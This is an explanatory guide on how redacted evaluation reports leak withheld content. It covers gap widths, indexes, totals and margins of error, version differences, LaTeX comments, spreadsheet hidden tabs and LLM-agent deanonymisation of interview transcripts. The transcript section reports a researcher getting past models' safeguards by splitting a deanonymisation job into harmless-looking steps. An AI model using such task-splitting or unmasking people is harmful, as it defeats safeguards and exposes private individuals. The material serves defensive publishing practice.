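The researchers built Edact-Ray, a tool that tests 80,000 guesses a second on an ordinary laptop, and ran it on public files. In about ten million US court documents, they found 710 with ordinary masking failures, which had left 6,541 names in the files as live text under a box.

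Researchers looked for properly deleted names in records released under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), inspector-general reports and a national security archive. They attacked a redaction only if it was clearly a name, came first on its line, and sat on a page that matched Microsoft Word's layout rules exactly. This left 711 redactions in the FOIA records, 58 in the inspector-general reports and nine in the archive.

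Bland and colleagues describe 348 of the 769 FOIA and inspector-general redactions as broken, meaning that Edact-Ray returned at least one candidate. It narrowed the list to a single name in only three cases, all in the FOIA records. The typical FOIA redaction still had 494 possible names, and the typical inspector-general one had 1,081. These lists are much shorter than the starting list of about seven million names, but an attacker would need other evidence to identify the right one. The nine redactions in the archive hid nationalities, which come from a list of only 509, and the tool narrowed five of them to a single answer.

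Some of the results were probably wrong. When the right name is not on Edact-Ray's list, the tool should return nothing, but another name may happen to fit the gap. The researchers estimated how often this happened from the names left readable in court files. About 71.7% of those had a form that was not on the list, such as "last name, first name", so roughly that share of the attacks should have returned nothing, but only 54.7% did. The difference suggests that about 17% of the attacks returned only wrong names.

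Bland and colleagues tested the attack on names that court files had left readable, after deleting them properly. The right name was on the list each time, and it was always among the candidates that remained. In two of the tests, the name was the only redacted word on the line. These left 24 and 210 candidates, and the true names were the 14th and 127th most common, respectively, so guessing the most common name would have failed both times.

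The attack can only rule out candidates, so it needs a list that contains the hidden text. Nobody can write such a list for a long passage. Ten words drawn at random from the study's dictionary of 63,054 English words contain about 159 bits of information, roughly ten times what the size of a gap reveals. In a sample of 100 real redactions, the researchers judged 26 to be phrases too long to attack. SoS-VO's *Redacted Documents Are Not as Secure as You Think*, a summary of *Wired*'s report on the study, also notes that large blocks of text seem to be safe.

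### Whether Word and Acrobat have changed

By the time the study came out in 2023, the makers of the two tools that left the full text in place had fixed them. Microsoft and Adobe had acknowledged that the attack was possible, but to the researchers' knowledge neither had made a change that would help much. Neither appears to have announced a fix since.

Adobe's redaction features do not hide the width of the missing text. According to Adobe's *Text redaction properties*, a user can print a label over a redaction mark and have Acrobat resize it to fit the redacted area, so the label is as wide as the missing text. In *Text surrounding redaction area disappears* (2025), a thread on Adobe's user forum, a user with several hundred redactions in each of nine documents wanted to control the size of the marks, and someone suggested drawing them by hand. By August 2026 Adobe was offering redaction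 through an AI chat, which may save time but gives no reason to expect gaps of a different size.

Larkmoor can check its own software in a few minutes by typing the same sentence with "Grok" and then with "Gemini", exporting both versions, redacting the name in each, and seeing whether the word after the gap is in the same place.

### Gaps in an evaluation report

Evaluation reports are a good target because the redacted words often come from short lists. There are few leading AI models and few organisations that test them, and governments publish lists of the pathogens and toxins they control. A reader who wants to identify Moss could start with a few hundred laboratories that do this kind of work, and a gap that leaks eight bits of information would cut a list of 300 to one or two.

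Ratings are even easier to recover. If Larkmoor blacks out a risk level that must be "low", "medium" or "high", the possible widths in Times New Roman are 3072, 6712 and 3641 font units, so a reader can identify the word from the width of the gap. The same goes for "pass" and "fail".

Numbers are much safer, because nearly all fonts give every digit the same width. The gap left by a score shows how many digits it had. If every whole number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, this reveals only about half a bit of the score's 6.7 bits of information, since 90 of the 101 possible scores have two digits. But it would reveal a perfect score of 100 and distinguish a 9 from a 12. Punctuation also takes up space, so a gap can show whether a score had a decimal point or a change had a minus sign. Because digits have equal widths, the gap left by a model name may reveal the model's family but not whether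 the version was 5 or 6.

A redacted name is easier to identify when it appears several times. Boxes of equal width suggest that the same name is under each. If the name is in Times New Roman in the text and in Calibri on a chart, the reader can measure each candidate in both fonts and keep only those that fit both gaps.

Transcripts and computer code usually appear in monospaced type, where the width of a gap reveals how many characters are missing. Wyatt points out that the Epstein files contain many pages in Courier, and that anyone can count the missing characters on those pages by lining up the gap with the rows above and below.

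### Comparing the defences

The best defence is still to replace the sensitive text with a fixed-length label in the source document before export. Word then lays out the line using the label, so neither the gap nor the shifts in character positions reveal anything about the original. Bland and colleagues think this is probably the only perfectly secure method.

The alternatives matter when a publisher has only the PDF. This table compares them on the six model names, so a blind guess is right one time in six.

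| Defence | What the gap still shows | Chance of guessing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length label in the source | Nothing about the name | 1 in 6 |
| Removing the whole line | Nothing about the name | 1 in 6 |
| Rounding every gap up to one large size and stripping the shifts | Nothing about the name, if the size exceeds every candidate | 1 in 6 |
| Monospaced type | Number of characters | 3 in 6 |
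| Turning the page into an image | Width to the nearest pixel | 5 in 6 |

The researchers mainly advise removing the whole line when redacting a name in a PDF whose text nobody may change, although readers lose some harmless words. If only part of the line can be removed, the extra words removed with the name must be hard to guess, because a reader who can fill them in from context can work out the width of the name.

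Rounding the gaps changes the layout of the page, which Edact-Ray can do automatically. It can also delete the black rectangle, whose width would otherwise reveal the size of the gap. Courts may forbid changes outside the redacted words, since readers want to know that the rest of a filing is authentic, but a developer publishing its own report doesn't have that constraint.

Monospaced type protects a redacted name well only when there are many possible names. The width of a redacted surname in Courier reveals 2.7 of the surname's 13.1 bits of information, which is little help to an attacker choosing among 150,000 surnames. But among the six models, Llama is the only name with five letters, Claude and Gemini have six, and the other three have four, so knowing the number of letters triples the chance of a correct guess.

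Rasterising the pages removes hidden text, but the width of the gap still gives away much of the same information. Bland and colleagues put each of 235,560 names into lines from court documents, in 12-point Times New Roman with Word's shifts in letter position, and counted the different widths. There were 2,017 on average, which is about 11 bits of information. Rounding the widths to whole pixels left 252 at 300 pixels per inch, or about 8 bits, and 377 at 600 pixels per inch, so a sharper image leaks slightly more. The true leak from a rasterised page is probably larger, because the grey pixels at the edges of letters can show positions finer than one pixel.

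Losing three bits of information may help protect a surname, but it adds no protection for the six model names, because even the closest two with different widths, Qwen and Llama, are about eight pixels apart in width.

A publisher could also put a false name in the source and redact that, which would lead attackers to the wrong name. Bland and colleagues list this as a possible defence. It is a bad idea for an evaluation report, because someone will eventually publish the decoy, and an innocent organisation will be blamed.

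The researchers also had to decide what was safe to publish, since their method could expose informants and witnesses. In the preprint, they said they would release tools for finding and repairing bad redactions but not their working models of Word. However, an appendix includes much of the code for Word's rules, which would help a determined reader rebuild those models.

### Language models and missing words

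Many language models learn by filling in hidden words, which is much the same task as undoing a redaction. In *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, Gusain and Leith (2024) used BART, a fairly small language model, to measure how much a redaction hides. They gave it redacted sentences and had it write several complete versions of each, keeping all the visible words. The more the versions differed in meaning, the more the redaction had hidden. BART's sentences were grammatical and plausible, but in one of the examples the word it supplied was wrong. Bland and colleagues, who knew of this work before it appeared, say the method works best on words such as "the", which identify nobody.

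Recent work has mostly tested how well models redact. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) contains 514 texts by individuals, companies and governments, 187 security policies, and a list of 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts. A model must remove the facts that a policy forbids and keep the others. This test is stricter than checking for deleted words, because a reader can still infer a fact from the rest of the sentence. More advanced models removed more of the forbidden facts but still had trouble keeping the permitted ones.

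*RedactionBench* (2026), from A10 Networks, compared 35 models at removing personal information and concluded that redaction that depends on context remains unsolved. Its scoring deliberately ignores formatting, so a phone number replaced by asterisks in the same arrangement gets the same credit as one hidden in other ways. This is fair for testing whether a model recognised the number, but a model could get full marks and still leave the length of every name visible. A publisher who uses AI to redact should therefore specify a fixed-length label and check that the model used it.

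No test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined a language model with measurements of the gap's width. Edact-Ray needed a person to choose the list of candidates. A current model could read the whole report and rank the most likely names, and a short program could then discard those that do not fit the gap. This would probably help most with phrases of a few words, which a list of names would not cover but which have only a few sensible completions. In 2023, Bland and colleagues expected large language models to make such attacks more effective.

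Better guessing also produces more convincing mistakes. If someone runs a guessing program on Larkmoor's report and announces that the graders came from a laboratory that wasn't involved, Larkmoor can hardly correct the error, because each name it denies shortens the list of remaining candidates.

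## Working out withheld content from what was published

Readers can often recover withheld content more easily than by guessing a name from the width of its gap. Another part of the report may mention the withheld item, an older version may still contain it, or a reader may be able to calculate it from the published numbers. If the report comes with transcripts, a reader can also search the web to identify the people in them. A publisher can follow all the advice on PDFs and still reveal withheld content in these ways.

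### The index to a deposition

In October 2020, after days of argument over the redactions, a US court released testimony that Ghislaine Maxwell, a former associate of Jeffrey Epstein, had given in 2016 in a defamation suit. The transcript included an alphabetical index of its words and the pages where they appeared. According to Above the Law's *Problems With Redactions* (2020), the redactors blacked out the sensitive words in the index but left the entries in their alphabetical places, and reporters at Slate used them to work out several names.

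Suppose a cookbook's index lists "caramel", then a black box, then "carrot". The hidden word must fall between them in the alphabet, and among common spices that leaves caraway and cardamom. The entry's page number is still visible, so the reader turns to page 40, finds a recipe for Swedish buns, and settles on cardamom. The width of the box would also be a clue.

The Slate reporters noticed two hidden words that appeared side by side on the same four pages, which suggested a first name and a surname. They also found a page listed in the index where the redactors had missed a name. In another case, a lawyer's office was on a street with the same name as somebody in the testimony. The redactors had reasonably left the address visible, but the index grouped words by spelling, so the street and the person shared an entry.

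Bruce Schneier, a security expert who at first thought the technique was new, added to his post, Schneier on Security's *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition* (2020), that somebody had used a similar one in 1991 to recover the Dead Sea Scrolls. According to a reader's comment on the post, academics controlled access to the scrolls, but someone reconstructed some of the unreleased texts from published concordances, which list each word with the places where it occurs. After the redactions in Maxwell's deposition were reverse-engineered, all the depositions the court released had redacted indexes, according to the Miami Herald's *More Maxwell documents are released*.

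The parts of an evaluation report that repeat its body text can reveal what was redacted there. The table of contents repeats headings, and a list of figures repeats captions. A chart's legend may still have an entry for a removed bar, and a linked image may have a descriptive file name like "moss-grading-round-2.png". If the report lists its partners alphabetically and "[name removed]" appears between Larch College and the Nettlefield Trust, the reader can tell that the name starts with L, M or N.

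Redactors can easily overlook the reference list. Many reports number their references in the order the text first cites them. If the text cites number 14 and then number 16, a withheld passage must have cited number 15, and the title of that reference probably reveals the passage's subject.

A contents page can also list a redacted section without revealing its length. In Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the contents page lists a redacted appendix and the one after it as both starting on page 100. Readers cannot tell whether the redacted appendix was short or the company closed up the gap.

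To catch these leaks, Larkmoor can keep a private list of withheld terms, with their abbreviations and nicknames, and search everything it plans to release for them. It should then delete whole entries from the contents page and the other lists, as one of Schneier's readers recommended for indexes, and have the software rebuild the lists from the edited text. Finally, someone should look for references that the public text never cites.

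### Totals, averages and margins of error

Larkmoor left the total for all 500 questions out of its report on Heron. Suppose a colleague who doesn't know why writes the report on a smaller model, Wren, which took the same five sets of 100 questions. The colleague withholds the hazardous score, publishes the other four as 70, 66, 64 and 60, and mentions that Wren got 62% overall. Then

0.62 × 500 = 310 correct answers in total, and

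310 − (70 + 66 + 64 + 60) = 50.

Wren scored 50% on the hazardous set. Rounding the total does little to hide this. If 62% is a rounded figure, the true total could be anything from 308 to 312 correct answers, so the hidden score is between 48% and 52%. Rounding to the nearest five per cent would turn the total into 60%, which fits anything from 288 to 312 correct answers. The hidden score could then be anywhere from 28% to 52%, but readers could still tell that Wren did much worse than the experts, who scored 72%.

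Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish a town's sales by industry and one industry has only one firm. Hiding that firm's figure doesn't protect it if the table gives a total, so they also hide a second figure, a practice called complementary suppression. If Larkmoor also hides the 60, readers know only that the two hidden scores add up to 110, so the hazardous score could be anything from 10 to 100.

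Hiding a second score doesn't always protect the first. If two hidden scores out of 100 added up to 193, neither could be below 93. The second score must also be one that readers can't estimate in some other way. If similar models always score about 60 on that test set, readers can again estimate the hazardous score at about 50. A table with both row and column totals needs more hidden figures, because any row or column that has one must have at least two. Larkmoor would do better to leave out the overall average, which is of little use to readers anyway because the five subjects are unrelated.

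Margins of error leak scores too, and a careful publisher is more likely than a careless one to make this mistake, because STREAM asks for a measure of uncertainty. The usual 95% margin for a score p on n questions is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

For Heron's withheld score of 58%, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) = 0.097, or 9.7 percentage points. If Larkmoor published "above novices, below experts, ±9.7 points", a reader could try every possible score in the formula and find that only 42%, 43%, 44%, 56%, 57% and 58% give 9.7.

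Readers may also work out the missing number from a later document. If Larkmoor withholds Heron's score of 58 this year and announces next year that Heron's successor scored 66, "a gain of eight points", readers can subtract to get the old score.

A colleague who has never seen the withheld score can check for this. Larkmoor gives the colleague every published number that depends on the score, including those in the press release and earlier reports, and asks for the lowest and highest values that fit them all. A spreadsheet is enough for one table, and an optimisation program can handle many linked ones. If the resulting range is narrower than the band Larkmoor meant to reveal, Larkmoor has to withhold something else too.

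### Copies that hide different things

Government files often go through several reviews, sometimes many years apart. Wellerstein (2021), in *How not to redact a warhead*, points out that reviewers judge differently even when they follow the same guidelines, and that a removal can draw attention to information when readers have several copies to compare. A reader with two copies can read whatever either one leaves visible, so a passage stays secret only if every copy hides it. If five reviewers each work on their own copy, and each catches a sensitive passage nine times in ten, the chance that all five catch it is

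0.9⁵ = 0.59.

Reviewers who share guidelines tend to catch the same things, so the real odds are probably better than that.

Removing text from a later edition can do more harm than leaving it in. In 2010 the US Defense Department objected to a memoir by Anthony Shaffer, a retired Army Reserve intelligence officer, after the publisher had printed it. The department bought and destroyed nearly all of the first printing, and a second edition came out with passages blacked out. A few copies of the first had already reached readers, and anyone with both editions could see which words the department wanted hidden.

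Something similar happened on a small scale with Maxwell's testimony. The court released the same documents several times while it dealt with objections from people named in them. The Miami Herald compared the versions and found that the one from December 2022 revealed a few new names but also blacked out one ordinary word, twice, which the newspaper then printed. Comparison is less of a problem when later versions only remove redactions. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the Justice Department released some heavily redacted grand jury records about Epstein and Maxwell, including a 119-page document that was entirely blacked out, and posted updated versions over the weekend. Comparing those versions shows which redactions the department removed, but no more of the text than it chose to release.

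The warhead in Wellerstein's title was exposed by a masking failure rather than by comparing versions. A 1999 Los Alamos National Laboratory report on the future of US nuclear weapons included drawings that somebody had censored by laying white paper over them and photocopying the page. The paper was too thin or the contrast too low, and a Reddit user raised the contrast on a scan until the outlines of the warheads showed through. The scan came from an archive for which the researcher Martin Pfeiffer had rescanned many documents from paper, because sloppy handling had corrupted the online copies. A new scan of an old page is another version and could show things that an earlier scan did not.

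Wellerstein doubts that the drawing did any harm. The general shape of such warheads was already public, and he knows of no such slip that helped a country build a bomb, since most of the difficulty lies elsewhere. He thinks political damage is more likely, because politicians can use such slips to demand more secrecy. His reasoning probably also applies to a leaked benchmark score, which is no use without a lot of other work, but it applies much less to a working elicitation prompt.

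Larkmoor can avoid most of these problems by keeping a single list of withheld passages and applying it to every copy, including those for partners and journalists. Before each release, someone should use a file-comparison program to compare the new version with every earlier one, and check each place where one has text the other lacks.

### Revised safety reports

Anyone who quietly edits a web page should assume that the old version survives, as the Justice Department's court filings did. Old files also remain in code repositories and on arXiv. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, logs changes to AI companies' safety policies and web pages in a tracker called Watchtower.

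Some developers log their own changes. Anthropic added a dated changelog to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, giving the old and new wording. One entry corrects a test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changes a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to cover "all future frontier models", to match the company's earlier promise. The first copy of the card, which has no changelog, is at a separate web address, so readers can check the log against it.

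A log like this is good practice for corrections, but quoting the old wording would republish anything hazardous that the change removed. Larkmoor could write "removed a detail of the elicitation method" instead. Even that gives a malicious reader a reason to look for an archived copy, so Larkmoor should first ask the archives to take the old file down. It should still log the change, because a tracker would probably notice it anyway and honest readers should hear about it from the publisher.

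Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the same model shows how much a revision can reveal. In it, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe is very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report on February 10, 2026, and gave METR an unredacted text the next day. METR sent back a draft review on February 25, and Anthropic shared a revised report on March 3. METR then published two reviews, one of each version. It expected Anthropic to update the public report along the same lines but warned that the wording might differ.

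The reviews make it fairly easy to see what changed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists, in an appendix to its second review, the criticisms METR dropped after the revision, two significant and six minor, and quotes the sentences that prompted most of them. If Anthropic deleted or rewrote one of those sentences, the old wording is still on METR's website. Anthropic knew this, because it had the right to review METR's text before publication. During that process, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. The earlier wording was never published, so readers can't compare the two.

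These revisions are documented, but recovering a withheld passage from them is only a possibility. In both its first and second reviews, METR counted five redacted passages, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. A reader who compares the two reviews can learn how Anthropic's argument developed, but nothing in them suggests that the hidden text can be recovered the same way. The risk for other publishers is that one version might include a passage that the next redacts, or that a reviewer might quote a withheld passage. Revisions of this kind are becoming more common. In May 2026, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of part of Anthropic's broader risk report, with an appendix on the differences.

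Omitting a statement that earlier reports included can also reveal information. If three of Larkmoor's reports state that the model found no unknown software flaws and the fourth leaves this out, readers will conclude that the model found some. METR similarly warns that staff who usually deny something reveal information when they decline to deny it. Larkmoor should either avoid such statements or be ready to explain their absence.

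### Finding the people in a transcript

A reader can sometimes identify a person from a transcript by comparing it with public information, even if the publisher has removed every name. The best evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic published on December 4, 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts.

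Within a day, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University had told Anthropic that AI agents could identify some of the scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li first had a model pick out the 24 interviews that discussed published work, then had an agent search the web for matching publications. The agent found the right publication for six interviews. Some were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that looked harmless. A seventh scientist's main project was apparently still under review, and Li expects more interviews to become identifiable as papers come out.

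Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked the same dataset without splitting up the task. They gave an agent profiles of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people and gave no answer for the other 22. By the researchers' own checks, nine of the names were right. They acknowledge they can't fully verify these figures, since only Anthropic knows who the interviewees were.

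The largest study of the dataset, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), covers all 1,250 interviews. It ran an agent up to four times on each promising interview and counted a match only if the agent named the same person at least three times, at least twice with high confidence. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. Again, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches.

To measure accuracy, Wen and Li also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best models identified 47% to 48% of them. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. The rates would be lower for the general population, because these people have a public presence online.

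Wen and Li then tried several defences on 143 of the interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already solved, so the success rates start high. The table gives the average for 12 versions of the attack.

| Change to the transcript | Characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and other named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
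| Masking them and paraphrasing the rest | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing telling details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking named entities is the standard method, but at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the people after masking. A job, a project and a date can together identify one person even if the text contains no names, so Wen and Li recommend removing combinations of details. Inserting false details worked slightly better on average, but an evaluation report can't include invented facts, and some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Telling the attacking model to respect privacy cut the success rate to 21.6%, but a publisher can't control an attacker's prompts.

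There seems to be no published case of people being identified from the transcripts of an AI evaluation, but the transcripts can contain identifying details. Participants in an uplift study may mention their training or their last project in their questions to the model. Red-teamers write as specialists, and graders leave comments. Many of these people are academics, who are easy to find. In Wen and Li's tests, attackers made a correct high-confidence identification for 51% of professors on average, compared with 6% of actors. If Larkmoor publishes a sample of transcripts and a grader at Moss has written "we saw this in our yeast study last spring", a reader may find the study, then the grader and then Moss.

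Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and that its redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Larkmoor should tell participants plainly that software may be able to identify them from what they write.

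Larkmoor can test a transcript by running the attack on it before release. Some of the best attackers were open-weight models, so it can run them on its own computers, although the queries will still go to the search engine. It should use several models and repeat the test, because one failed attempt is weak evidence that a transcript is safe. In Wen and Li's first pass over Anthropic's interviews, the agent found only the dataset for 60 transcripts. When they ran those 60 again, 11 led to a person.

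If the test keeps succeeding, Larkmoor can keep the transcripts and publish statistics about them. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups designed studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data for them, and they received only aggregate results. Small groups can make even averages unsafe. If the 12 participants in an uplift study averaged 55 points, and the 11 who were not doctors averaged 54, the one doctor scored

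12 × 55 − 11 × 54 = 66.

Larkmoor should therefore never publish averages for two groups that differ by only one person.

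## Cleaning source files, spreadsheets, repositories and metadata

Larkmoor could remove Heron's hazardous score of 58 from its PDF beyond recovery and still publish it in another file. The score is also in the LaTeX source, the spreadsheet behind the charts and the logs of the program that marked the answers. The people who approve the report may not know that the logs exist, because a program created them.

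### Notes in LaTeX source

LaTeX authors write plain text mixed with commands, and a program turns it into a PDF. The program skips anything that follows a percent sign on a line, which is called a comment. Authors use comments for notes to one another, and they often put a percent sign in front of a paragraph instead of deleting it, in case they want it back. These comments can reach the public through arXiv, which requires the source of any paper written in LaTeX.

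In 2023 Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Readers found commented-out passages in its source about the model's toxic output and how it complied with intellectual property law, and the passages soon spread on Twitter. According to *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller et al., 2026), the largest study of such leaks, the omission was deliberate. But authors also cut weak passages or shorten papers that are too long, and someone reading the source usually can't tell why a passage was cut. A dropped passage may therefore embarrass a developer more in the source than it would have in the paper, because readers will assume the company was hiding it.

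A percent sign is only one way to keep text out of the PDF. These lines produce a page that contains only the first sentence:

```
The fifth set was the hardest.   % Heron only got 58 on it
\iffalse  Heron got 58 on the fifth set.  \fi
\newcommand{\note}[1]{}  \note{Are we hiding the 58?}
\end{document}
Old draft: Heron got 58.
```

The second line is in a branch that LaTeX never takes, the third defines a command that discards its argument, and the last comes after the end of the document. Deleting only the text after percent signs removes only one of the four instances of 58.

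Pennekamp and colleagues checked all 2.7 million arXiv papers that had source files at the end of 2025. They looked for comments and other text with no effect on the PDF, unused files, and metadata. To exclude templates and boilerplate, they ignored anything that appeared in more than two papers. Even so, 88% of the papers contained hidden information. Much of it was harmless, such as an abandoned sentence or a disabled table. A language model flagged 7% of authors' comments as sensitive. The researchers compared its judgements with their own labels for 500 comments and estimated that at least 3.6% of authors' comments were actually sensitive.

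The most serious leaks were rare. In 128 papers, the researchers confirmed 265 API tokens, which are passwords that let a program use an online service. Links in the source let anyone edit 699 Google Docs, and in 18 cases the researchers could reach survey data about a study's participants. Some authors had left notes admitting weaknesses in their method that the published paper did not mention. An evaluation team could easily leave a similar note beside a score it was unsure about.

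Another 269 papers used LaTeX packages made for redaction. An author who writes

```
Secret ingredient: \censor{cardamom}
```

gets a black bar in the PDF and leaves the word in the source. The bar is also as wide as the word, so it gives away the width even to readers who never download the source.

Names in the source can also end up in a PDF that otherwise looks clean. Authors label sections and references in the source, and hyperref, a widely used package that makes links clickable, writes those labels into the PDF. If Larkmoor's section on grading has the label "sec:moss-grading", software can read Moss's name in the PDF even though it isn't visible on the page. Larkmoor should rename such labels before it compiles the report.

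An author who discovers a mistake can upload a corrected version, but arXiv keeps the old one and its source available for download, even if the author withdraws the paper. Pennekamp and colleagues warned 2,660 authors about what they had found. Seven replied that they had since uploaded a clean version, unaware that the old source was still public. arXiv can take source files down on request, but it does not advertise this, and the Internet Archive and others hold copies. An author can change a leaked password or close a shared document, but has no similar way to make a leaked elicitation prompt useless.

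Few people may be reading papers' source files, at least for now. In May 2025 the researchers put web addresses in the source of one of their own papers. By the time they wrote up the study, somebody had visited the addresses that also appeared in the PDF, but nobody had visited those that were only in the source. The test covered a single paper and could not detect anyone who read the source without visiting the links.

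### Cleaning tools and their mistakes

Pennekamp and colleagues tested six free programs for cleaning LaTeX source before upload, including two that arXiv recommends, on small files that hid text in various ways. None passed every test, and none removed metadata.

Google's arxiv_latex_cleaner is the best-known tool for cleaning LaTeX source. Researchers ran it on the 2.32 million papers that they could still compile. It removed something from 91% of them, but on 19% it crashed, stopped the paper from compiling or visibly changed the output. On half of the papers it deleted necessary files or kept unnecessary ones. Thousands of comments survived, and some contained links to the authors' shared drafts.

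The tool makes these mistakes because it searches for patterns of characters regardless of what they mean. For example, a percent sign in a code sample is part of the paper, but it looks just like the start of a comment.

The researchers wrote their own cleaner, ALC-NG, which analyses the structure of the source and records which files LaTeX opens while it compiles the paper. It passed all their tests and removed something from 98% of the papers, but it failed or changed the result in 15%. The same team wrote the tool and the tests, so another group might find cases the tool misses.

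Pennekamp and colleagues also tried both programs on the *Sparks* source, which contained 206 unused files. Google's cleaner removed the passages that had drawn attention, but it needed manual help, left some unused files, deleted a file the paper needed, and altered text in the paper's code listings. ALC-NG produced a clean source and an identical PDF.

Larkmoor should delete its sensitive passages by hand first, so it doesn't depend on a cleaner to find them. It can then run the cleaner to catch leftovers, compile the cleaned source in an empty folder, and compare the new PDF with the old one page by page.

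### Searching for what is left

A cleaner removes everything the paper doesn't need, whatever it is. A scanner looks for particular kinds of content, so it also works on files a publisher wants to keep. Older scanners look for strings in known formats, such as the fixed opening characters of some companies' API tokens. They miss a comment like "log in as judge, the password is the name of the cake", which a person would understand.

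In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 language models could find sensitive comments better than TruffleHog, a popular pattern-based scanner. They wrote 300 comments, 200 of them with invented sensitive content, and scattered them among real comments from 1,000 papers. The models had to label each kind of sensitive content, such as passwords, personal details, peer reviews and quarrels between co-authors.

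| Scanner | All labels right | At least one label right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (open-weight) | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 93.3% |
| TruffleHog | under 10% | under 10% |

The comparison is partly unfair because TruffleHog wasn't designed to detect quarrels. But it also found only four of the 50 passwords and other credentials, while all three models in the table found all 50. Current models would probably do better.

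The team then took the comments from a random sample of 100,000 arXiv papers, removed boilerplate, and ran Qwen on the remaining 6.6 million or so. The run took a little over five hours and cost $50.40, plus $37 to download the papers. Qwen flagged 9,926 papers, or nearly one in ten. The researchers checked every password by hand but only about a tenth of the findings on personal details, reviews and quarrels, so the overall rate depends largely on the model's judgement.

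They estimate that the same search of all arXiv would cost about $3,300, which many attackers could afford. A publisher can scan its own release for far less. About 4,600 papers in the sample had LaTeX source with no comments. Papers from large companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were overrepresented in this group, so some developers probably clean their source routinely.

Larkmoor should run the scan on its own computers, as Pennekamp and colleagues did, because sending unreleased files to an outside service is itself a disclosure. It should also give the model the private list of withheld terms, because a model told to look only for passwords is unlikely to flag the number 58.

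### Spreadsheets

Hidden data in spreadsheets has done far more harm than LaTeX comments. On August 3, 2023, somebody used WhatDoTheyKnow, a website that publishes freedom-of-information requests and the answers, to ask the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) how many officers and staff it had at each rank. The ICO's *Penalty Notice Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2024) describes what happened next.

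An employee downloaded a workbook from the personnel system. Its only worksheet listed everyone who worked for the police, and the employee added more worksheets to do the counting. When the answer was ready, the employee deleted all the other visible tabs but missed the original list, because Excel shows only as many tabs as fit on the screen and marks the rest with three dots.

The head of workforce planning checked the figures. The official handling the request tried and failed to copy the table into a letter and attached the whole workbook instead. The communications department then approved it. None of them noticed the dots or knew what they meant.

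The workbook went online at 14:31 on August 8 with the surnames, initials, ranks and work locations of 9,483 people. It was public for two hours and 20 minutes before the website hid it, four minutes after the police asked. Within a week, the PSNI announced that dissident republicans, some of whom want to kill police officers, had the list. By the end of August, staff had made 3,954 requests for help with their safety. The ICO fined the PSNI £750,000, reduced from £5.6 million under its policy of fining public bodies less.

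All the reviewers looked at the same visible tab, so adding another reviewer would probably not have helped. The staff had followed the procedure, which included checks of spelling and the requester's contact details but none for hidden data.

The British Ministry of Defence had already made a similar mistake, which became public only in 2025. In February 2022 an official sent a file outside the government's systems, believing that it named 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. According to Civil Service World's *‘Serious departmental error’*, the file contained data on 18,714 applicants, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023.

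By July 2025 an estimated 7,355 people were eligible for resettlement as a direct result of the leak. The Ministry of Defence put the cost at around £850 million, before any compensation, according to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025). The BBC's *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reports that the ministry had told staff before the leak not to share files with hidden tabs.

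A glance at the size of the file might have helped more. It had 33,000 lines, according to Holly Bancroft of *The Independent*, which is

33,000 ÷ 150 = 220

times as many as a list with one line for each of 150 people. The ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach* (2025), its guidance on hidden data in spreadsheets, recommends checking whether a file is larger than its contents should make it.

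That guidance covers other dangers besides hidden tabs. Filters can hide rows, and data may sit in cells far to the right of the visible table, where Excel's Document Inspector, a tool for finding hidden content, does not detect it. A workbook may also store copies of data from other files it links to.

Excel's most dangerous feature for an evaluator is probably the pivot table, which summarises long lists. Suppose Larkmoor has a worksheet with one row for each of Heron's 500 answers, and uses a pivot table to count the correct ones in each set. If it deletes the worksheet and the pivot table's row for the hazardous set, the pivot table may still hold a copy of all 500 rows, which a reader could open with a few clicks. An Excel chart pasted into a Word document may also have its whole workbook embedded in it.

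The safest format is CSV, a plain text file with commas between the values. It holds only one worksheet and cannot store pivot tables or links, and any hidden columns are visible in a text editor. Formulas are also lost, so Larkmoor should explain its calculations in a note. After the PSNI leak, the ICO's *Information Commissioner calls on public authorities to stop using spreadsheets* (2023) told public bodies to stop uploading original spreadsheets in answer to information requests.

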